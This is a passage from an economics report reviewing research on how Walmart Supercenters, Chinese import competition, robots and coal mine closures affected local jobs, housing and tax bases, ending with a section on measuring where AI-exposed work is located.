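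### Poverty among local residents

Lehner and colleagues followed individuals instead of counties, using a national survey that has interviewed the same families since the late 1960s. They studied about 4,700 people aged 15 to 55 whose county got its first Supercenter between 1993 and 2006, and matched them with similar people in counties without one. They kept following people who moved away.

| Outcome | Average effect over the ten years after opening |
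|---|---|
| In poverty | +2 percentage points (16%) |
| Household earnings per year | −$4,230 (6%) |
| Government transfers per household per year | +$200 (16%) |
| Income taxes per household per year | −$920 (5%) |
| Working in retail | +1.3 percentage points |
| Employed | No significant change |

The poverty measure already counts taxes and benefits, so poverty rose despite the extra transfers. The effect grew to about 3 percentage points after ten years. By then, the average county in the study had three Supercenters. Together, the higher transfers and lower taxes cost public budgets about $1,120 per household each year.

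The poverty rate rose by about 5 percentage points among people who had no job before the store opened, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points among those who had one. The difference by education was much smaller, with increases of 2.2 points for people without a bachelor's degree and 1.5 points for graduates.

Lehner and colleagues found no loss of employment, while Wiltshire found fewer jobs. Both could be right if some people who lost their jobs found work in another county. The survey sample may also be too small to detect a change of 2 or 3 percent.

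If employment held steady, household earnings must have fallen because people earned less per hour or worked fewer hours. The shift into retail explains little of the fall. Even if 1.3 percent of adults moved into retail and each lost half their pay, average earnings would drop by less than 1 percent. Most of the 6 percent fall would have to come from people in other jobs, which is a very large effect for a chain of stores.

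Some of the harm may have had other causes. Within each state, Walmart tended to choose more rural counties with fewer educated residents, and workers there may have been falling behind anyway. Lehner and colleagues matched people on their circumstances four years before a store opened, and trends in poverty were similar until the store opened. But matching cannot account for later shocks, such as factory closures, that were more common in the counties Walmart chose.

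### Lower prices and who gains

Shoppers benefit from Walmart's lower prices. Wiltshire cites an estimate that the savings on groceries at Supercenters are worth 3 percent of average household income. Lehner and colleagues cite other research which found that Walmart's arrival cut average retail prices by 7 to 13 percent over the following years.

Lehner and colleagues tested whether such savings could cancel the rise in poverty. A 10 percent price drop on a tenth of a household's spending would shrink the estimated increase in poverty from 2 percentage points to 1.7. A 20 percent drop on a fifth of spending would still leave an increase of just under 1.5 points.

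People who shop elsewhere may save nothing when a Walmart opens. Some researchers found that competing supermarkets cut their prices when Walmart arrived. But *The Competitive Effects of Entry* (Arcidiacono, Ellickson and colleagues, 2020) found that a new Supercenter had no effect on its rivals' prices, even though supermarkets near Walmarts tend to be cheaper. *Competing with Costco and Sam's Club* (Courtemanche and Carden) found that existing grocers charged more after a Costco opened, perhaps because they stopped competing for the most price-conscious shoppers.

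Wiltshire concludes that workers lose more than shoppers save, but this depends on his less certain estimate of earnings. For a household that lives on $50,000 a year in wages, savings of 3 percent are worth $1,500. An average earnings loss of 4.3 percent would cost it $2,150, leaving it $650 worse off. With the uncorrected estimate of 1.6 percent, it would lose $800 and come out $700 ahead.

Who gets the savings and who bears the losses matters more than the average. A retired couple on a pension gets cheaper groceries and has no wages to lose. A worker at a bakery that loses its orders may save a few hundred dollars on food but lose much more in pay. In the smallest towns, residents with a car can drive to the Walmart, but those without one may lose their local shop and get nothing in return. Walmart's shareholders also gained as its yearly profit rose from $2.1 billion in 1990 to $13.6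 billion in 2005, but little of that profit would have stayed in the host towns.

So households with secure incomes probably gained overall, while poor or jobless people of working age probably did not. The evidence does not show whether the average household gained or lost.

### How far a store's effects reach

The damage to supermarkets was very local. *Wal-Mart and the Geography of Grocery Retailing* (Ellickson and Grieco, 2012) tracked American supermarkets from 1994 to 2006 and found that a new Supercenter harmed only rivals within two miles, even in rural areas. It mostly made already declining stores shrink faster. New competitors kept opening nearby at about the same rate. Arcidiacono and colleagues also found that sales fell by 16 percent at supermarkets within a mile of the new store and by much less farther away.

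This seems to conflict with the losses Stone found in towns up to 20 miles from a Walmart, but the difference is in what people were buying. Groceries spoil and households need them every week, so a long drive for them is rarely worthwhile. A family might travel much further for clothes, toys or tools that it buys a few times a year. Stone's figures for food fit this explanation, since grocery sales rose in the medium-sized towns without a Walmart even as most other shops there lost trade.

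The two-mile limit also applies only to competing supermarkets. A dairy 30 miles away could still lose orders if the shops it supplied lost customers, so the finding does not contradict the county-wide losses Wiltshire found.

Ellickson and Grieco found that large supermarket chains suffered most and that small grocers were almost unaffected. Walmart's earlier discount stores, by contrast, drove many small shops out of business. Small grocers had already faced decades of competition from large chains, and those that survived served customers the chains did not, such as people without cars. Some of Iowa's hardware stores adapted similarly. Stone recalls that they stopped trying to match Walmart on toys and sporting goods and concentrated on better service.

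### Online retail

Online retail lets distant suppliers sell to local customers without opening a store nearby. Mail-order companies already did this, and in 1995 Stone listed them among the new competitors of Iowa's shops. A household that orders online makes no trip, so distance no longer protects local shops as it once did.

The big-box studies suggest that clothing, toy and specialty shops would face competition over a much wider area than one Walmart can serve. Restaurants and hairdressers would be safer from direct competition, but no nearby store would draw extra customers into town for them. The new jobs would be in warehouses and delivery, often in a different county from the shops that lost sales.

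These predictions are harder to test than the effects of a Walmart, which opens on a known date at a known address. Online retail, like AI services sold from a distance, became available almost everywhere at about the same time. Comparing places with and without a new warehouse would not solve this problem, because the warehouse may take sales from shops hundreds of miles away.

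## Import competition and industrial robots

Chinese imports and industrial robots removed work from an area, whereas a bypass or a Walmart changes where customers go. When an American furniture maker lost its orders to a factory in China, no nearby town gained them. A carmaker that installed welding robots kept its customers but needed fewer welders. Both shocks hit traded work, so they may be a better guide to AI's effects than bypasses are, although they hit different places and people from those AI is likely to affect.

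### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, estimated how much of this competition fell on each of 722 commuting zones. They divided the growth in each industry's imports among areas according to where the industry's workers were:

exposure of an area = the sum, over all industries, of (the area's share of the industry's national jobs × the growth in imports from China) ÷ all workers in the area

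Suppose an area has 50,000 workers, including 2 percent of the country's furniture workers. If furniture imports from China grow by $5 billion, the formula assigns the area $100 million of that growth, or $2,000 per worker. An area with as many factory workers who make cement would have almost no exposure if China sold little cement to the United States. Manufacturing's share of local jobs explains less than a quarter of the differences in exposure, so the comparison is mostly between areas whose factories made different things.

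Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories too and hide some of the harm from import competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used China's sales to eight other rich countries as an instrument. If China sold more toys in Germany and Japan as well as in the United States, the cause was probably in China. This method would mislead if some other change, such as automation, had weakened the same industries in all the rich countries. But the areas later hit hardest by Chinese imports had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s, and the link between factory job losses in the 1980s and later exposure to those imports was weak.

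### Lost jobs and lower pay

The table shows the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over ten years. From 2000 to 2007, exposure grew by about that much more in an area at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Adults working in manufacturing | −0.60 points |
| Adults working in other jobs | −0.18 points (not significant) |
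| Adults unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Adults neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Employment rate, adults with some college | −0.42 points |
| Employment rate, adults without college | −1.11 points |
| Average weekly earnings | −0.8% |

In an area with 100,000 working-age adults, about 600 fewer people would work in factories and about 770 fewer would work at all. Other local employers did not absorb the displaced factory workers. Most people without jobs had stopped looking, and the rise in the number of people on federal disability insurance equaled about a tenth of the fall in employment.

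Earnings fell outside manufacturing but not within it. Factories may have laid off their lowest-paid workers first, which would raise the average pay of those who remained. In other sectors, more people were competing for jobs, and former factory workers had less to spend locally.

Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition eliminated about 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly a fifth of the total decline. They calculated this national figure from differences between more and less exposed areas, so it would be too high if the same trade had led factories in less exposed areas to hire more people.

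### Losses that outlasted the shock

China's share of American manufacturing imports stopped growing around 2010, when it was 23.4 percent. In 2018 it was 23.6 percent. If local economies adjusted within a few years, the exposed areas should have been recovering by 2018.

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the US areas more exposed to Chinese import competition had not recovered by 2019. Import competition accounted for 51 to 59 percent of the fall since 2000 in the share of adults working in manufacturing, depending on the data source. The lasting fall in the overall employment rate was 74 to 97 percent as large as the manufacturing loss caused by imports. Government benefits replaced little of the lost income.

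The damage lasted longest in areas with few graduates and a narrow range of industries. Of the 38 areas with the largest predicted losses, 33 had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing in 2000. Graduates made up less than a fifth of the working-age population in 33 of the 38. Similarly, employment rates in coal regions were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980.

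### The jobs that came back

An area can add jobs while its employment rate stays low. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used payroll records from 43 states to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table compares an area whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an area of average exposure. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

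| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The last two rows can both be true because the exposed areas also gained residents. Suppose an area starts with 10,000 working-age adults, of whom 7,500 have jobs. If it gains 210 jobs and 400 adults, its employment rate falls from 75 percent to about 74 percent. The fall in the employment rate is statistically significant for 2010 but not for 2019.

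More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, followed by retail and restaurants. The new jobs paid much less than the lost manufacturing jobs. Over 80 percent of the lost jobs had been in the middle or top third of American earnings, while 62 percent of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third.

Growth in local services is surprising in a place that has lost its exports, because residents have less outside income to spend on them. Autor and colleagues suggest that pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, replaced some of that income. As former factory workers aged, these programs paid for their care, which supported jobs in local clinics and nursing homes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

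The size of the rebound is less certain than the loss of factory jobs. The 2025 study found that the working-age population in exposed areas grew about 5 percent relative to average areas, or 3 percent after adjusting for earlier growth. The 2021 study by Autor and colleagues found no clear change in the working-age population and a relative fall in the number of foreign-born residents. It adjusted for how many residents were immigrants or graduates at the start, while the main estimates in the 2025 study adjust only for region and manufacturing's share of jobs. Some of the later growth may therefore reflect the exposed areas' initial characteristics rather than import competition.

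### Who took the new jobs

Workers who moved from local factories to other local employers accounted for only 6 percent of the growth in jobs outside manufacturing. Most of the growth came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first American job.

Women accounted for almost three-quarters of the net gain in jobs, and college graduates for more than 95 percent. Most of the gain went to American-born Hispanic workers and to immigrants, many of them Asian. Employment fell among white and Black Americans without a degree.

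The factory workers' own records show a smaller loss of employment than the area figures might suggest. For every 1,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 and were still of working age in 2019, an extra standard deviation of exposure had these effects:

| Situation in 2019 | Change per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| Still in manufacturing in the same area | −12 |
| In another job in the same area | +25 |
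| Working in another area | −16 |
| Employed anywhere | −3 |

In 2010, the fall in employment had been close to 10 per 1,000. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, so the study's phrase "permanent falls in employment" is too strong for the average factory worker. The earnings losses lasted longer, and Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers never fully recovered them. The lowest-paid did worst, mainly because fewer of them moved up into well-paid jobs. Fewer workers in the middle third moved up into the top third, too, even among those who stayed in manufacturing.

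More than half of the long-run fall in factory jobs came from young people never taking one. A factory can shrink by a third over 15 years just by not replacing the people who retire. Layoff counts then miss the people who lose out, such as a 19-year-old who would once have followed a parent into the plant.

### Why so few people left

Workers in the exposed areas became less likely to take a job elsewhere. By 2019, the number who had done so was lower by 0.3 percent of the initial working-age population. Economists had expected workers to leave areas that lost jobs and move to places with better prospects until wages and employment rates evened out.

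Fewer workers also arrived from other areas, and this reduction was twice as large, at about 0.6 percent. Moves between areas therefore reduced local employment on balance, but only because fewer workers moved in. Unlike the British figures on railway closures, American payroll records can distinguish more departures from fewer arrivals, though they miss anyone who moves away and does not find a job.

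Some groups did leave exposed areas. The 2021 study by Autor and colleagues found that the number of residents aged 25 to 39 grew by about 4 percentage points less in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to import competition than in one at the 25th. The 2025 study found that graduates became more likely to take jobs elsewhere, while people without degrees became less likely to do so.

Autor and colleagues offer several reasons for the low mobility, without choosing among them. Moving costs money that a laid-off worker may not have, and it means leaving relatives who might help with childcare or rent. Public benefits and cheaper local housing also make it easier to stay. The areas where a furniture worker would look first for a job may have been losing factories at the same time.

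The last reason would apply to AI if AI reduced demand for the same occupation everywhere at once. A customer-service worker in a shrinking call-center town would then gain little by moving to another call-center town.

### National growth and local losses

Textiles, clothing, furniture, toys, electronics and a few similar industries were the most exposed to Chinese competition. They accounted for over 90 percent of the manufacturing jobs that exposed areas lost to it, but they employed fewer than 5 percent of American workers in 2000, so the national economy could grow even if they collapsed.

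Suppose a country has 100 areas with 100,000 jobs each. Five of them lose 10 percent of their jobs, or 50,000 in total, while the other 95 each grow by 1 percent and add 95,000 in total. National employment rises by 45,000, and most people live in areas that gained jobs. In the United States, the national employment rate rose by 0.2 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, but some areas fell more than 7 points behind the average and others pulled more than 8 points ahead.

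Cheaper imports also benefited shoppers everywhere, including in places with no factories to lose. Economists who model trade with China generally find that it produced a small net gain for the country. But Autor and colleagues calculate that, even with generous estimates of what shoppers saved, average real incomes fell in many areas.

In an opinion column about AI, the economist Michael Hicks argues that the national labor market adapted smoothly as factory jobs disappeared between 1979 and 2009, and that the harm was confined to certain places. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. The China studies support his view that the harm was geographically uneven, but they do not show that a new technology will always create enough jobs elsewhere.

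### Robots in America and Germany

Robots are technically more similar to AI than imports are, because they do a worker's tasks inside the same firm. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) measured each American area's exposure to robots much as the China studies measured exposure to imports, by combining the area's mix of industries with the growth in robot use in each industry. They used European adoption to predict where robots would spread for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

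| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Employment rate | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| In an exposed area, relative to others | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| In the country as a whole | −0.2 points | −0.42% |

The national effects are smaller because robots make goods cheaper, which benefits people in other areas. They are also less certain, because Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a model of trade between areas to calculate them. Each robot eliminated about six jobs in its own area and about three nationally. The United States added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so total job losses were much smaller than those attributed to Chinese imports.

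Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs there fully offset the fall in manufacturing employment that robots caused. Workers already at firms that adopted robots became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role. As in the American areas exposed to Chinese imports, much of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing.

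German unions and works councils, which give employees a say in how a firm is run, may have encouraged employers to retrain workers. Whatever the reason, the same machines had different effects in the two countries, so a robot's abilities do not determine how many jobs a region loses.

Trade with China also did less damage in Germany. Autor and colleagues point out that German exports of cars and machine tools to China grew alongside imports, so some regions gained jobs while others lost them.

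In an early draft of *Untangling Trade and Technology*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2012) studied American areas with many routine jobs that office computers could take over. Between 1990 and 2007, overall employment did not fall in these areas, but it did in areas exposed to Chinese imports. Computers did only some of the tasks in many jobs, while imports could replace everything a factory made.

### Where these cases fit AI badly

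Chinese imports and robots mainly hit factory towns and people without degrees. Brookings' *Countering the geographical impacts of automation* forecast that AI would hit the same kinds of places, but it was published before language models could write software and draft reports. Much of the work AI can now do is office work, often in large cities with many graduates.

That difference could make recovery easier, because graduates move more readily and educated areas recovered better from the China shock. But graduates also took nearly all the net new jobs in the exposed areas. If AI reduces demand for graduates, an area could lose the workers and employers that helped other areas recover. The experience of factory towns cannot show which effect would be larger.

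A local business may use AI as well as compete with it. The 2021 paper by Autor and colleagues describes a French study by Aghion and colleagues that separated Chinese imports that competed with a firm's products from those that resembled the parts and materials it bought. Only the competing imports predicted job losses. By analogy, an accounting firm that uses AI to serve more clients might keep its staff, while one whose clients use AI to do their own accounts would lose work. Both firms would get the same score on a measure of which tasks AI can do.

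AI may also spread faster than robots did. A factory has to buy each robot, install it and rearrange the production line around it, and American firms took more than a decade to add one robot per thousand workers. An office can start using AI software in a day, although reorganizing its work may take years. If employers reorganize quickly, more of the job losses would have to come through layoffs rather than retirement and reduced hiring.

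## How lost jobs turn into the decline of a town

When a town's main factory closes, the damage can spread. The laid-off workers spend less in local shops and restaurants, and some of those may close too. Some people move away, and house prices fall. The town then collects less tax but still has to maintain the same roads and water pipes, so it cuts schools and other services, which gives more people a reason to leave. These further losses are second-order decline, and together they can exceed the loss from the factory closing.

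Economists have measured the effects on jobs, house prices and tax revenue fairly well. They have weaker evidence that ordinary shops close, and the idea that worse services drive more people away is mostly an inference.

### Local jobs that depend on traded work

The local multiplier is the number of local service jobs a place gains or loses for each traded job it gains or loses. The economist Enrico Moretti published the best-known estimate in 2010. *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2012) summarizes that estimate and estimates that the multiplier in Sweden is only about a third as large.

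Using census data on American cities from 1980 to 2000, Moretti found that when a city's traded jobs grew by 10 percent, its local service jobs grew by 3.3 percent. Cities had almost five local service jobs for every traded one, so each new traded job came with about 1.6 new local ones.

The multiplier should be larger for skilled jobs because better-paid workers have more to spend locally. Moretti estimated that each skilled traded job supports 2.5 local jobs and each unskilled one supports 1.0, but the standard errors were 1.5 and 1.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance. *Local job multipliers revisited* (Osman and Kemeny, 2022) provides better evidence that higher-paying traded industries support more local jobs.

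Most later estimates of the average multiplier are well below 1.6. Van Dijk (2015) replicated Moretti's study with an instrument he considered more credible, then tried several methods in *Robustness of econometrically estimated local multipliers across different methods and data* (2018). Bartik and Sotherland produced their own estimates in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (2019), and What Works Growth averaged the results of existing studies. Some of these sources include the original traded job in the multiplier, so the table shows their figures with that job subtracted.

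| Source | Extra local jobs per traded job |
|---|---|
| Moretti's 2010 study | 1.6 |
| What Works Growth | 0.9 |
| Van Dijk, 2015 | 0.84 |
| Van Dijk, 2018 | 0.17 to 0.93 |
| Osman and Kemeny | 0.5 |
| Bartik and Sotherland | About 0.5 |
| Moretti and Thulin, for Sweden | 0.5 |

A multiplier between 0.5 and 1 therefore seems more likely than 1.6, and small towns are probably at the low end. Osman and Kemeny found smaller multipliers in smaller places, where residents do more of their shopping elsewhere, so some of the second-round losses occur in nearby towns.

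Coal mining suggests that losing jobs hurts a local economy more than gaining the same number helps it, though these studies mostly treat the two effects as equal in size. *The Economic Impact Of The Coal Boom And Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2005) studied four American states. During the 1970s boom, every 10 new coal jobs created 2 other local jobs, but during the 1980s bust, every 10 lost coal jobs eliminated 3.5. At those rates, a county that lost 100 coal jobs and then regained them all would still have 15 fewer other local jobs than before.

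The losses were larger after 2011, when cheap natural gas closed more than half of the mines in Appalachia. In *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures*, Nason, Scavette and Stephens (2026) compared 81 counties where the number of mines fell with 39 where it did not. By 2021, the first group had lost one other job for every coal job lost. Nason and colleagues attribute this to miners' pay, which was 53 percent above the local average in 1986 and 102 percent above it in 2011.

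In the study's breakdown by industry, the job losses outside mining were mainly in industries that may have served the mines, such as transport and business support. If they did, the loss of orders from the mines mattered more than the drop in miners' spending, and a town whose main employer buys little locally would lose fewer jobs.

### A town that loses 500 traded jobs

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the two multipliers. A town has 10,000 jobs, of which 2,500 are in traded work and pay $60,000 a year. The other 7,500 are in local services and pay $36,000. An employer cuts 500 of the traded jobs.

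| | Multiplier of 0.5 | Multiplier of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Traded jobs lost | 500 | 500 |
| Local jobs lost | 250 | 800 |
| Share of all jobs lost | 7.5% | 13% |
| Yearly pay lost | $39 million (9%) | $59 million (14%) |

Lost spending alone could hardly eliminate 800 local jobs. Suppose that a share *s* of every dollar earned in the town becomes pay for another local worker, who spends the same share in turn. Adding up all the rounds gives

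extra local jobs per traded job = (traded pay ÷ local pay) × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A multiplier of 0.5 requires *s* to be 0.23, and a multiplier of 1.6 requires it to be 0.49. A household is unlikely to pass on half its income to local workers when it pays taxes and a mortgage and buys its car and clothes from distant companies. A multiplier of 1.6 would be more plausible if the employer had also bought a lot from local suppliers.

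The multiplier in this formula also depends on pay. If the lost jobs had paid $120,000 instead of $60,000, the same *s* of 0.23 would give a multiplier of 1.0.

This part of the chain also ends on its own. When *s* is 0.23, the first round removes $6.9 million of local pay, the second $1.6 million and the third less than $0.4 million. A town that keeps shrinking for decades must be shrinking for another reason, such as new job losses, the state of its housing or worsening public services.

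### Whether shops close and people leave

Studies of import competition provide little evidence that shops close. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) uses the same measure of exposure to Chinese imports as Autor, Dorn and Hanson. In the working-paper version, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker had no significant effect on the number of workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which would include most shops and restaurants. The number with 50 to 499 employees fell by 1.9 percent and the number with 500 or more fell by 2.9 percent, but many of the workplaces lost may have been the factories themselves.

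Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 study likewise found no statistically significant loss of jobs outside manufacturing. A shop can lose sales for years before it closes, because the owner can cut staff hours or accept a lower income.

The evidence on whether people leave varies with the kind of shock. Few people left the areas hit by Chinese imports, while British districts that lost their trains ended up with fewer skilled workers. *Cultural and public services as factors of city resilience* found that Canadian cities grew more slowly after large factories closed or cut jobs, with the greatest shortfall among young and less skilled people.

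Bassler, Rinz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these studies disagree only because they use different data and periods. In *A Shock by Any Other Name?*, they measured several kinds of shock in the same way, using American tax records. Trade shocks still had little effect on migration, but broader changes in job growth had a clear one. Stronger job growth raised arrivals by about 5 percent and reduced departures by nearly 3 percent. By the same logic, a town that loses jobs would shrink more because newcomers stay away than because residents leave. Bassler and colleagues warn against applying results from one kind of shock to another.

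### Why houses slow the decline and change who lives there

A house can be built in months but lasts for decades. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005) argue in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* that this durability is the main reason cities shrink much more slowly than they grow. Suppose a modest house costs $100,000 to build. If more people want to live in the city, builders add houses, so the population grows and prices stay near $100,000. If demand falls, prices may drop to $60,000 and construction stops, but the existing houses remain and most still attract residents at the lower price.

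Glaeser and Gyourko tested this on 321 American cities with at least 30,000 residents in 1970. Among shrinking cities, each additional 1 percent of population lost over a decade went with a fall of about 1.8 percent in house prices, while among growing cities each additional 1 percent gained went with a rise of only about 0.2 percent. Decline also lasted longer than growth. A city that lost an extra 1 percent of its population in one decade typically lost another 1 percent in the next, while a city that gained an extra 1 percent typically gained less than another 0.5 percent.

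These are correlations, as Glaeser and Gyourko acknowledge. They also used winter temperature as a more independent test, because Americans have increasingly moved to warm places. Among warmer cities, a January that was 10 degrees Fahrenheit milder was associated with about 7 percent more population growth per decade. Among colder cities, it was associated with almost no difference in population but 6 percent more house price growth. This fits the theory, although the difference in price growth between warm and cold cities was not statistically significant.

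Cheap housing also affects who stays and who moves in. Suppose an engineer in a declining city could earn $20,000 more in another city, where rent is $6,000 higher. She would be $14,000 better off if she left. A retired man gets the same pension in either city, so he saves $6,000 by living in the declining one.

In the 321 cities, a 10 percent greater loss of population over a decade was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower share of college graduates. This relationship disappeared when Glaeser and Gyourko adjusted for house prices, but not when they adjusted for poverty, climate and region instead. They conclude that cheap housing attracts less educated residents. The test is not decisive, because residents' lower earnings may partly explain the low house prices.

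The study doesn't cover small towns, where the process could be faster. If a house is worth less than a new roof, its owner may abandon it instead of repairing it.

### The tax base

American local governments raise about 60 percent of their own revenue, and property taxes make up about four-fifths of their tax income, so falling house prices directly threaten their budgets. The table shows the changes Feler and Senses found with an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Revenue and spending are measured per resident.

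| Outcome | Change relative to less exposed areas |
|---|---|
| Median house value | −5.4% |
| Local tax revenue | −1.7% |
| All locally raised revenue | −2.9% |
| Transfers from other governments | No significant change |
| Education spending | −0.9% |
| Public transport spending | −2.4% |
| Public housing spending | −6.8% |
| Public welfare spending | −7.7% |
| Police and fire spending | No significant change |
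| Property crime | +3.5% |

These results are among the best evidence for any step between lost jobs and a town's decline. *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) found them generally robust. The estimated fall in tax revenue is more reliable than the larger estimated fall in all locally raised revenue, which includes water bills and the investment returns of staff pension funds.

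All these changes are relative to less exposed areas. Between 2000 and 2007, house values and local revenues rose even in the most exposed quarter of areas, but by less than in the least exposed quarter. A town that loses jobs during a national housing slump could do much worse.

Tax revenue fell by less than house prices, partly because officials can raise the tax rate. Research cited by Feler and Senses found that officials typically offset about 60 percent of a change in house prices this way. This reduces the loss to the budget, but homeowners pay a higher rate on houses that are worth less.

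On average, state governments did not make up the shortfall. Their transfers fell substantially when the rest of the state was also exposed to Chinese imports, because state revenue was shrinking. A town is therefore safer if its state has a wide range of industries.

More invented numbers for the town that lost 500 traded jobs can show how a modest fall in revenue becomes a large cut in services. Suppose the town has a budget of $50 million, with $20 million from the state, $15 million from property taxes, and $15 million from sales taxes and fees. House prices fall by 10 percent with the low multiplier and 20 percent with the high one. Property taxes fall in proportion to house prices, and sales taxes and fees in proportion to local pay.

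| | Multiplier of 0.5 | Multiplier of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax lost | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Sales taxes and fees lost | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| Total revenue lost | $2.9 million (6%) | $5.1 million (10%) |
| Cut to flexible spending | 14% | 26% |

The last row assumes that $30 million of the budget is fixed. The town has to repay its debts, pay its retired staff and maintain every water main, even if some houses along it are empty. The whole cut then falls on the other $20 million. Feler and Senses did not measure fixed costs, so the size of this effect is an assumption.

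Feler and Senses found that services got worse as more people needed them. Schools had more students per teacher, although other research suggests that teenagers in exposed areas were staying in school longer. Spending on welfare fell even though poverty rose. Poverty also rose among residents of counties where a Walmart Supercenter opened.

Worse services may not drive people away. Feler and Senses found no significant fall in population in the exposed areas between 1990 and 2007, so any effect was too small or too slow to show up. It could still matter over several decades, or if it mainly affects families with enough money to move.

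### What stops the decline

Commuting can protect a town if there is work within reach. If 200 of the 500 laid-off workers in the example find equally well-paid jobs in a nearby city, the second-round loss shrinks by 40 percent, from 250 local jobs to 150 at the low multiplier. The commuters also keep their homes in the town and pay property tax there. But they may do more of their shopping in the city, and they compete with its residents for jobs. Nason and colleagues found that unemployment rose in nearby counties with no net mine closures, probably because of this competition.

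Pensions keep coming after a factory closes, so shops that serve retired people lose less trade. New benefits for people of working age help local shops much less. In the areas exposed to Chinese imports, Feler and Senses found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced yearly wages by $549 per adult and raised government transfers by only $17. Public payrolls last only as long as the government maintains them. Goulburn, for example, lost hundreds of railway jobs.

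A university that enrolls students from elsewhere does traded work, because those students bring in money from outside. Hospitals mostly treat local patients, but national insurance programs such as Medicare pay much of the bill. Universities and hospitals also employ graduates, and the damage from Chinese imports lasted longest in areas with few graduates. But university towns differ from factory towns in many other ways, so this does not prove that a university would have saved Youngstown.

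Other employers may hire some of the workers who lose their jobs. *Big plant closures and local employment* (Jofre-Monseny, Sánchez-Vidal and Viladecans-Marsal, 2018) studied 45 large Spanish factories that moved abroad between 2001 and 2006. For every 10 jobs that a factory cut, local employment in its industry fell by only 6 or 7, because other firms in the industry expanded. Other firms are less likely to expand if the whole industry is in trouble.

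Governments often pay new employers to come, and the multiplier affects whether that is worth the money. Mercedes received incentives worth about $165,000 per job to build a factory in Alabama, according to Moretti and Thulin. Counting the additional local jobs, the cost per job was about $63,000 if each factory job created 1.6 others, and $110,000 if it created 0.5. Bartik and Sotherland found that high-tech jobs, which many towns hope to attract, have an unusually large multiplier only in places that already have many high-tech firms.

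Even long declines can end. Glaeser and Gyourko list 39 American cities of at least 100,000 people that lost population in the 1950s. Of these, 37 also shrank in the 1970s, but only 22 did in the 1980s and 23 in the 1990s.

### Towns that outlived their purpose

Some towns have kept growing long after losing the reason they were founded. In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied American towns that grew up at portages, where rapids or falls forced traders to unload their boats and haul the cargo overland. Many of these towns, such as Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, are on the fall line, where rivers drop from the hills to the coastal plain of the eastern and southern United States. Merchants and warehouses settled there, and mills later used the falling water for power.

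Canals and railways made the portages useless during the nineteenth century, and water power also lost its importance. Bleakley and Lin found that these places were still much more densely populated than their neighbors at the end of the twentieth century, with no sign that the gap was closing. They identified portages by where rivers cross the fall line, so they did not pick only towns that had succeeded. Their findings suggest that a town can outlast its original advantage.

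Bleakley and Lin argue that a town can outlast its original purpose because people and businesses benefit from being near one another. A merchant in Richmond had customers, suppliers and workers close by, and would have lost them by moving to an empty site. New industries had the same reason to choose Richmond, so the town could replace its original trade with others. Durable buildings could explain why a town survives for a few decades after its purpose has gone, but not for more than a century.

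Portage towns are strong evidence that a town does not automatically decline after losing its original trade, but they had advantages that many struggling towns lack. When their trade ended, the population around them was growing fast and new industries needed sites. A town in a region with few new residents or businesses is less likely to replace the trade it loses. Bleakley and Lin measured mainly where people lived, so their results do not show what happened to the boatmen and haulers who lost their work.

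## Where AI-exposed work is done and where job losses have appeared

Second-order decline begins with an initial loss of jobs. For AI, that loss would occur in places where people do work that software can take over, and researchers have mapped those places in some detail. They have much weaker evidence on where AI has already eliminated jobs, because most studies cover the whole United States and do not compare towns.

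### From occupations to a map

Researchers first score each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Many American studies use scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In one version, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to achieve that. Suppose the model alone could halve the time for four of an occupation's ten tasks, and could do the same for two more with extra software. The occupation would score (4 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 50 percent.

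The next step is to weight these scores by the local mix of jobs:

exposure of an area = the sum, over all occupations, of (the occupation's share of local jobs × its exposure score)

The table applies this to two invented towns with 10,000 jobs each.

| Type of work | Exposure score | Jobs in the office town | Jobs in the factory town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and analysis | 80% | 2,000 | 500 |
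| Office support | 70% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Health care and teaching | 30% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Shops and restaurants | 20% | 2,000 | 2,500 |
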